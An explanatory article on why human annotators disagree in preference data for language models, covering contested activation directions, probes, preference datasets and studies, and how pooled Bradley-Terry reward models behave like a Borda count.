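# Contested and ambiguous concepts in language models, and disagreement in human preference data

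## What is a contested direction in a language model?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, and its developers then adjust it using human judgments. They show a person, called an annotator, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The two responses and the annotator's choice form a preference pair. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train the model toward the kind of response people choose.

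Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better, and researchers have begun to look for that disagreement inside language models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is contested if moving a response along it makes some annotators like the response more and others like it less.

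For example, a person who has taken antidepressants for a year and feels well might ask a chatbot whether they can stop now. A cautious answer declines to advise on the dose, urges the person to talk to their prescriber before changing anything, and gives a number to call if their mood drops. A direct answer explains that stopping abruptly can cause dizziness and bad sleep, and that doctors usually lower the dose in steps. It also lists signs of relapse to watch for and mentions the prescriber once, at the end. Both answers are accurate and clearly written, but one annotator, Ruth, prefers the direct answer, while another, Sam, prefers the cautious one.

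### From choices to scores

The usual procedure, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes it, is to collect comparisons, fit a reward model to everyone's pooled judgments, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's score. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The training data contain no correct numbers, only choices, so something has to connect the two. That something is normally the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

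P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of 1 point, and 88% with a lead of 2. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

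If three quarters of annotators pick the direct answer, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1 points in its favor. If they split evenly, the best-fitting gap is zero. An even split might occur because every annotator chooses at random, because half reliably want directness and half caution, or because nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either/or choices cannot distinguish these cases.

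What sets Ruth and Sam apart from the coin-tossers is persistent disagreement: ask each of them again and each gives the same answer as before. Saravanan and colleagues measure it as the variance, across annotators, of each person's average answer. With choices coded as +1 and −1, a population split evenly between steadfast Ruths and Sams scores 1, and a population of coin-tossers scores 0. (Where such differences come from is a separate matter; Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the sources into the data, the task and the annotators.)

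### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, each block in a sequence then rewrites those vectors, and a readout layer converts the final result into a prediction of the next token (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregate and conquer*). The vectors between the embedding and readout layers are called activations. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers often take the activations at its last token. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* with an open reward model of 8 billion parameters, which gave them 4,096 numbers per response.

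The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in a space (Park, Choe and Veitch, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*). Its best-known illustration comes from older systems that gave each word a fixed vector. In some of them, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

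The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is taken as a claim about every concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that directions still approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range. No counterexample can refute the weaker claim that models represent some concepts linearly, because it can always be counted among the concepts that models represent in other ways. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset.

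In a 2023 experiment, researchers used a linear method to read the state of the board from the activations of a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When they tried to identify whether a square held a black or a white piece, accuracy was only 62 to 75%. It reached 99% when they tried to identify whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. The activations encoded the board in terms of the current player and the opponent, which the researchers hadn't tried at first. Similarly, someone who looks for "harmlessness" in a reward model and finds nothing may have missed it because the model represents it in different terms.

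### How to compute a direction

The simplest method for finding a direction is difference-in-means, which averages the activations for texts that have some property, does the same for texts that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose a model represented each text with two numbers instead of 4,096. Two direct answers are at (5, 1) and (7, 3), and two cautious ones are at (1, 4) and (3, 6). The direct answers average (6, 2) and the cautious ones (2, 5). Subtracting the cautious average from the direct one gives (4, −3), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.8, −0.6), a direction of length one that points from cautious to direct.

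Projecting a new text onto this direction means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. A text at (5, 2) gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. The average direct answer projects to 3.6 and the average cautious one to −1.4. The midpoint between them is 1.1, so the new text falls on the direct side. *AmbiSteer* (2026) applies this midpoint rule to models that take both images and text, separating responses that acknowledge an ambiguity from those that settle on one interpretation. In the layers where the paper's experiments intervene, the rule sorts at least 99.2% of responses correctly.

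The general form of this device is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and checks whether the result is positive. The weights are commonly chosen by logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best separate the labeled examples. These weights may not point along the concept, and Marks and Tegmark explain why in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). If direct answers also vary in length, and the model's direction for length overlaps with its direction for directness, logistic regression tilts away from directness to cancel the interference, whereas difference-in-means does not.

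Marks and Tegmark tested the effect of the tilt. They used difference-in-means and logistic regression to compute "truth" directions from statements about cities, then pushed a model's activations along each direction while it judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means the model came to treat the false statements as confidently true, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In a model five times larger, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

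A probe can also reach high accuracy by detecting the wrong property. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this on an image-recognition network. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses, collected horseless pictures that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures labelled as horses. Across 148 concepts, the original probes averaged 81% accuracy, while the probes that had never seen an example of their concept averaged 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The second horse probe had presumably learned to detect things that often appear with horses, such as fields and fences. A probe for directness in a language model could likewise be detecting the absence of a phone number.

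Even a probe that has found the right property shows only that the information is present. Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing this from the claim that the model uses the information to produce its output, since testing for use requires changing the activations and observing what happens.

All these methods need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

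activation ≈ constant + (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

Nearly all the feature strengths are zero for any given text. The dictionary Eldagla and colleagues used has 16,384 features, of which 256 can be active at a time. Someone then has to read the texts that activate a feature and work out what it stands for. The concept a researcher cares about may not correspond to a single feature.

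### Ambiguous words and contested ones

Ruth and Sam might disagree because they understood the question differently. "Can I stop now?" could mean "can I stop today, all at once?" or "is a year long enough?" Cautious advice suits the first reading better than the second. If this were the only reason they disagreed, pointing out the two readings would end the dispute.

Some disputes over a word continue even when both sides know that they use it differently, and each side gives real arguments that its own use is the proper one. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, with art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life as his examples. People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may mean different things by "work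 of art".

Gallie used an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, to explain how such a dispute could be reasonable. The sport has no points or judges, and "the champions" are whoever plays it best. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy, and another on spin. Every bowler needs some of each, so the teams' supporters are arguing about how to weight qualities they all recognize.

Gallie drew a list of conditions from this. People must use the concept to credit some valued achievement. The achievement must be complex, open to rival descriptions that rank its parts differently, and liable to change with unpredictable circumstances. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the concept and have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie saw that a word that merely confuses two separate concepts could meet all these conditions, so he added two more. The rival uses must descend from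 an exemplar whose authority all sides accept, and it must be plausible that competition between them sustains or improves on the exemplar's achievement.

"Helpful" meets many of Gallie's conditions. It is a word of praise, and it covers both informing people and keeping them safe. Ruth and Sam could fully explain to each other how they rank these two aims and still choose different answers. "Helpful" fits the other conditions poorly, because an annotator working alone may not know that anyone disagrees, and there is no generally accepted exemplar of helpfulness. "Contested direction" therefore uses "contested" in a weaker sense than Gallie's. It requires only that preferences run in opposite directions, so a mere difference of taste over bullet points would qualify.

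Psychologists make a related but different distinction. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) separates divergence, where people reach different judgments about the same thing, from misalignment, where they represent the thing differently. (Misalignment here does not mean AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.) Divergence is a distance between judgments, while misalignment is usually measured by asking people how similar various items are and comparing the patterns in their answers.

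People can differ in how they picture a situation, in how they judge it, or in both. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII held incompatible pictures of the solar system that gave nearly the same predictions for where the planets would appear in the sky. Two people may agree that scientific research produces vaccines but disagree about mandates because one of them trusts scientists less. A preference label records only the judgment. If Ruth and Sam prefer different responses, they may picture the person asking in the same way but weigh the risks differently, or Sam may picture someone in danger and Ruth someone who has already decided. Their labels would be the same in both cases. Two annotators who agree on a pair may also have done so for unrelated reasons.

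### Concept, contested and ambiguity directions

The direction computed above, from cautious to direct answers, is a concept direction. It is based on two sets of text and no annotator preferences. Finding out whether people disagree about it requires preference data that records who expressed each preference.

Many reward models compute their score by projecting the activations onto a direction, so it is natural to give each annotator their own direction. Eldagla and colleagues do this by adding a personal deviation to a shared direction. Suppose two numbers describe each response, one for directness and one for clarity. Ruth's score is twice clarity plus directness, and Sam's is twice clarity minus directness. The direct answer has directness 1, the cautious one has directness −1, and both have clarity 1. Ruth gives the direct answer 3 and the cautious one 1, so by the Bradley-Terry formula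 she picks the direct answer 88% of the time. Sam's scores are the reverse, so he picks it 12% of the time.

The average of Ruth's and Sam's directions is the consensus direction. It gives a score of twice clarity, and the two answers score equally on it. Directness is the contested direction, because Ruth's score rises along it while Sam's falls. If Ruth cared about clarity three times as much as Sam did, clarity would still not be contested, because both scores would rise with it. Directness would still be contested if three people scored like Ruth for every one who scored like Sam. The average score would then rise with directness, but Sam's would still fall.

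An ambiguity direction involves no preferences. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, start from ambiguous sentences paired with rewrites that settle the meaning. One of their illustrations of ambiguity is "Where is the bank?", which might concern money or a river. For each pair they subtract the activations of the clear version from those of the ambiguous one, and then they average:

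ambiguity direction = average of (activations of ambiguous sentence − activations of clear rewrite)

Nikas and colleagues compute separate directions for pragmatic, lexical, scopal and syntactic ambiguity, so referring to a single ambiguity direction is a simplification even in their work. They do not claim that these vectors are the model's own representation of ambiguity. They compare the ambiguous sentences themselves, whereas *AmbiSteer*'s direction separates ways of responding to an ambiguity.

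| | Concept direction | Contested direction | Ambiguity direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from | Texts with and without a property | Preferences, with a record of who chose what | Ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites |
| In the antidepressant example | The answer is direct | Ruth's score rises and Sam's falls | "Can I stop now?" has more than one reading |
| Leaves open | Whether anyone cares | Why they differ | Who takes which reading, and what they prefer |

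A contested direction can also be a concept direction, as directness is in the example, but it doesn't have to be. It may be a blend of directness, length and warmth that has no name in English. Answers may also differ along a concept direction that no annotator cares about. People can disagree sharply even when the question is clear.

A persistent split in preferences does not guarantee that anyone can find a contested direction. Eldagla and colleagues' method recovered useful personal directions for invented annotators with opposing tastes. But on PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of real preferences, the personal deviations did not reliably improve predictions of choices kept out of training. Eldagla and colleagues note that individual preferences might still exist in these collections, but in a weaker form or one their method cannot detect.

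## Why do people disagree when they compare model responses?

Most public preference datasets give only one label per pair, from a single annotator or a majority vote, so they can't show where annotators disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and studied the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

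MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, and they could call one response significantly or slightly better than the other, or call the two tied. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each. Its annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness instead of choosing between the two, and Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

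Annotators were divided on about 39% of the response pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair counted as divided if annotators favored different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

### Ten sources of disagreement

From each dataset, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about. They listed ten sources of disagreement in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares of pairs with each cause add up to more than 100%.

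| Source | Example of a divided pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underspecified task** | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| **Style:** format | A numbered list or headings, to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
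| **Style:** aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| **Style:** complexity | A more or a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals:** safety | Rejecting physical discipline for pets, or listing acceptable kinds | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals:** capabilities | Declining to solve a garbled sum, or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
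| **Refusals:** comply or refuse | Helping to design a video game about overthrowing the US government, or declining | 5% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** two refusals | Two ways of objecting to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors** | Two different algorithms offered for the same mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier studies found that annotators favor longer responses on average, but they often disagree about how much detail a response should have. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to a difference in prompts, since MultiPref includes some from a dataset that Anthropic built to study harmlessness.

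Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and interpretations, which they estimate are involved in over 75% of divided pairs. But they inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. Even when one response is seven times as long as the other, the annotators may have disagreed about something other than length, or one of them may have clicked at random. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. And the samples were so small that a share of 4% or 5% represents only a few pairs.

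### Reward models and AI judges on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give similar scores to two responses that divide annotators. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from an open language model with 8 billion parameters, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label separately. They then measured the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

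On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 79% when annotators agreed, 80% when they were divided, and 82% when different annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. Training on every label lowered these figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, so the model became less confident overall but remained about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, training on majority labels produced a small difference in the right direction, with an average confidence of 75% on agreed pairs and 72% on divided ones.

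Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the gap between the two scores to detect divided pairs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair looks more divided than a randomly chosen one people agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, at 0.49 and 0.40.

A different design predicts both an average score for each response and how widely annotators' scores will spread around it. It raised detection of divided pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and still picked the preferred response as accurately as Bradley-Terry did. A model that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Despite these improvements, a developer who relied on either model to find divided pairs would still make many mistakes.

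Developers often replace human annotators with a judge, a language model that picks the better response. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on two preference datasets. In MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 74% of those on which they were divided. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 65% and 57%.

The judge also predictably favored certain types of response when annotators disagreed. When they were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the compliant one won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Between two refusals, those that encouraged seeking professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly said they couldn't comply lost 71%. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, and responses that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.9.

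A judge's habits can distort a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant response every time. A model would lose points if its developers had chosen to make it refuse doubtful requests.

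### Are the labels preferences at all?

Zhang and colleagues ask why annotators' preferences differ, while Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether the annotators had preferences at all. They start from survey research, where researchers have long had the same doubt. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no settled opinion.

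Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but answers because someone has asked. A constructed preference is a judgment that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It partly reflects what they care about, but it may change with the wording. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as an annotator misunderstanding the task. Only a genuine preference should stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

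They tested for these categories in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, though for some conversations the researchers asked them to raise their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

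Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so each response normally has one rater. The dataset links each person's ratings to a detailed profile, but it seldom has two people judging the same thing. However, Kirk and colleagues found seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked whether God exists, and report that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. Participants also disagreed about which model was best, and the most popular model among US participants had only a 45% chance of being someone's top choice in an opening turn.

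In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. They rated only the prompts and had no model responses to compare.

#### The test on PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They report 136 inconsistent cases among 683 (19.9%). In an appendix, they report about 55% among 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but the larger pool may include different responses to the same prompt, which a careful person would score differently.

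The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One participant greeted a model with "Hello" three times, received the same friendly reply each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers couldn't think of any preference that would explain this. Another participant scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on the next. A third participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

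The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classifications also depend partly on the coding rules. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they had already decided that such content gives no plausible basis for a preference. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

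A person's scores can change while their preference stays the same. Someone who moves a slider without seeing the number might give two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next. Both scores have dropped by 20 points, but the person still prefers the first response. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

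#### The test on PluriHarms

PluriHarms tested whether people rate equivalent prompts equally, using only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. Up to 100 people rated each pair, producing 673 observations.

On the three equivalent pairs, a person's two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of observations, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Differences of more than 30 points were most common on a pair of questions, worded in different technical terms, about how to push a nuclear reactor to higher power while overriding its safety systems. On this pair, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, and one person scored the first version 100 and the second 0. The rate was 22% for a pair about finding security flaws in an app and 5% for a pair about the education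 of Goldman Sachs executives.

The overall figure of 16.7% therefore depends heavily on two pairs of prompts, and on one person's judgment that the prompts in each pair were equivalent. The Goldman Sachs prompts aren't the same question, since one is about the degrees that senior executives commonly hold and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. On the four pairs that did differ in harmfulness, 7.9% of observations went in the wrong direction by more than 15 points. A follow-up survey had just 15 participants and two pairs of prompts.

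Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency biases the results. For each person, they divided the variance of ratings within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected for a random set of prompts that the person had rated. They treated a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences. People with high ratios rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing these people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

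This ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves, because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm. Someone who separates mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones will have varied ratings within that theme, and so will look less consistent than someone who gives every such prompt a 95. The 18.6% shows that it matters whose ratings a developer keeps, but not that the discarded ratings were noise.

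### Same evidence, different thresholds

Two people can notice the same things in a text and still set different thresholds for a label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied this in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the label. The annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of those (42.6%), nobody had chosen "normal", so they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

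Careless reading does not seem to explain these disputes, because pairs of annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as each other, as did pairs who agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of words both annotators highlighted by the number that at least one of them highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

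Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as a difference in thresholds, with one annotator needing more than another before calling something hate speech. The overlap makes misreading an unlikely explanation for most of the disputes. But an annotator who wasn't sure what counts as hate speech could also highlight the slur, as everyone else did, and then guess. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to distinguish differences in thresholds from noise.

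They also trained classifiers on the posts. A classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of agreed posts and 58% of divided ones. Training it on the proportion of annotators who chose each label made almost no difference. A version that averaged separate outputs for each of 106 annotators matched the majority on 83% of agreed posts and 55% of divided ones. However, when this version was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was only 50%, compared with 71% for the classifier trained on majority labels.

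*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more raters per item. Raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. In the smaller part of the dataset, 123 raters in the US each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. In the larger part, 173 raters in the US and India shared 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

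The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe. DICES can show how a large group's opinions of one reply are distributed and whether they vary with age, gender or ethnicity, but not which of two replies anyone would prefer.

Experts also rated the 350 conversations, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. One would expect this pattern if the experts had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues caution that separating sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design will take more work.

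Ratings can also differ because people use a scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) model a rating as two steps, in which a rater first perceives how severe a problem is and then converts that perception into a number. If one person gives a reply 2 out of 4 for harm and another gives it 4, they may see different amounts of harm, or the first may save the top score for something worse. Direct comparisons avoid differences in how people use the scale, because a person who scores everything lower can still rank the responses in the same order.

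### Which causes could produce a contested direction?

Random error is unlikely to produce a contested direction, because someone who clicks at random doesn't consistently favor or oppose any feature. Systematic error is harder to recognize. An annotator who reads the scale backwards will be consistent, and so will look like someone who disagrees with the majority. But this annotator's ratings will also favor false statements and garbled sentences, which real dissenters dislike as much as everyone else does.

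Underspecified tasks should produce disagreement even among careful readers, including language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that models and people gave to the same texts. When two human coders disagreed about a text, the models agreed much less with a third human coder and disagreed more with each other. Ambiguity in the texts or instructions would explain why people and models have trouble with the same texts, and a dispute over values might too, but individual carelessness wouldn't.

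An ambiguity in one prompt is unlikely to produce a general direction. The two ways to pretend to be a database server have little to do with the two meanings of "Where is the bank?" But an ambiguity in the instructions affects every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator might take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. These two would repeatedly disagree in the same way, which could produce a contested direction. Asking them about the same pair twice wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding, since each would repeat the same answer.

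People with different thresholds can disagree about whether more of a trait is better, but only for some responses. Suppose answers are rated from 0 to 10 for caution, and Ruth likes them best at 3 and Sam at 7. Both prefer an answer at 2 to one at 1, and an answer at 8 to one at 9. Between answers at 4 and 6, Ruth chooses 4 and Sam chooses 6. If a dataset contained only answers below 3, both would seem to want more caution.

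People who value the same qualities can still disagree if they prioritize them differently. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes seven annotators who compared AI-written stories and whose agreement was only 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet for six of the seven, their overall choices matched their judgments of at least one quality well, and the qualities differed from person to person. Some cared more about a clear narrative, others about emotional immediacy. This is evidence that they weren't choosing at random, though people who like a story may also rate its individual qualities more generously.

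Suppose one reader scores a story as three times its clarity plus its immediacy, and another scores it as its clarity plus three times its immediacy. Both readers want more of each quality, so neither quality is contested. The contested direction is the trade-off between them. An edit that adds one point of clarity and removes one point of immediacy raises the first reader's score by 2 and lowers the second's by 2.

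Demographic data are a weak guide to such differences. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that prompt features explained 27% of the variance in harm ratings, while annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included trait interactions. Much of the variation in that dataset comes from the prompts by design, which limited how much traits could explain. Even so, someone who wants to know what an annotator values will need that annotator's own choices.

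Those choices may still not reveal whether two people differ in their values or in how they understand the instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that these two kinds of difference can be hard to separate even in principle. They cite a rule that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but making it precise requires deciding whose idea of freedom or equality the model should follow.

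## What does a reward model lose when everyone's labels are pooled?

Once developers pool everyone's labels, Ruth's choice of the direct answer and Sam's choice of the cautious one become contradictory labels for the same pair, with no record of who gave which.

A linear reward model scores a response by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose half the annotators add *a* points to an answer for each unit of directness, and the other half subtract *a* points. When two answers differ only in directness, the two halves have equally strong and opposite preferences, so each answer wins 50% of the comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 50% win rate means equal scores, so the pooled model gives directness a weight of zero, which is the average of the two groups' weights.

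The size of *a* makes no difference. As long as the two halves balance, annotators who barely notice directness produce the same pooled model as annotators who care about nothing else. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this hides with two responses. One is worth 2 points to everyone, and the other is worth 3 points to half the people and 1 point to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer might prefer the response that leaves nobody with 1 point. With one label per person, the developer can't tell that this choice exists, because people who were indifferent between the responses would also split 50/50.

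Cancellation can also distort the weights of other features. Ruth's score was twice clarity plus directness, and Sam's was twice clarity minus directness. Suppose one answer is clearer than another by 1 point and more direct by 2. Ruth scores it 4 points higher, so she picks it 98% of the time. Sam scores the two answers equally, so he picks it 50% of the time. Together they pick it 74% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05 points, even though the difference in clarity alone adds 2 points to the gap for each of them.

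If all the other pairs in the data differed only in clarity, the best-fitting pooled model would give clarity a weight of 2 and directness a weight of −0.47. It would penalize directness even though Ruth's and Sam's weights on it average to zero. The directness weight is guaranteed to be zero only if the clearer answer is the less direct one as often as the more direct one.

### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. They prove, without assuming a linear model, that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

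The Borda count of a response is its average win rate:

Borda count of A = average, over the other responses X, of P(A preferred to X)

The theorem assumes that the number of labels is unlimited, that the pairs are sampled uniformly at random from all possible pairs, and that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Otherwise, raising the score of a response whose predicted rate was too low, or lowering the score of one whose predicted rate was too high, would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst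 Zermelo about scoring tournaments.

The Borda count can give a different result from majority rule. Suppose annotators compare three answers to the antidepressant question. A is the direct answer and C is the cautious one. B explains how doctors lower the dose but tells the person to call their prescriber first. 55% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

A beats each of the others with 55% of the votes, so its Borda count is 0.55. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 0.725. C gets 45% against A and nothing against B, an average of 0.225. B comes first, although a majority prefers A to B. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a comparison of each response with itself as a tie, which changes the numbers but not the order.)

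The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. They imply the following probabilities:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, although each answer's average win rate is correct. For example, A wins an average of 55% in both columns. The reward model predicts that most people prefer B to A, and more labels would not correct this, because the scores already fit an unlimited number of labels as well as any scores can.

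Choosing B may be sensible, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability, and note the standard criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer could reasonably want either kind of answer, but a developer who fits a reward model to pooled labels is using the Borda count, whether they know it or not.

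The choice can have a large effect when the developer optimizes the language model against the reward. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × score), where β sets how hard the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. B scores 0.53 points higher than A, so if β is 1, B becomes 1.7 times as likely relative to A as it was before. If β is 10, B becomes about 200 times as likely, and the model would almost never produce A, although it was most people's first choice.

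### What else decides the winner

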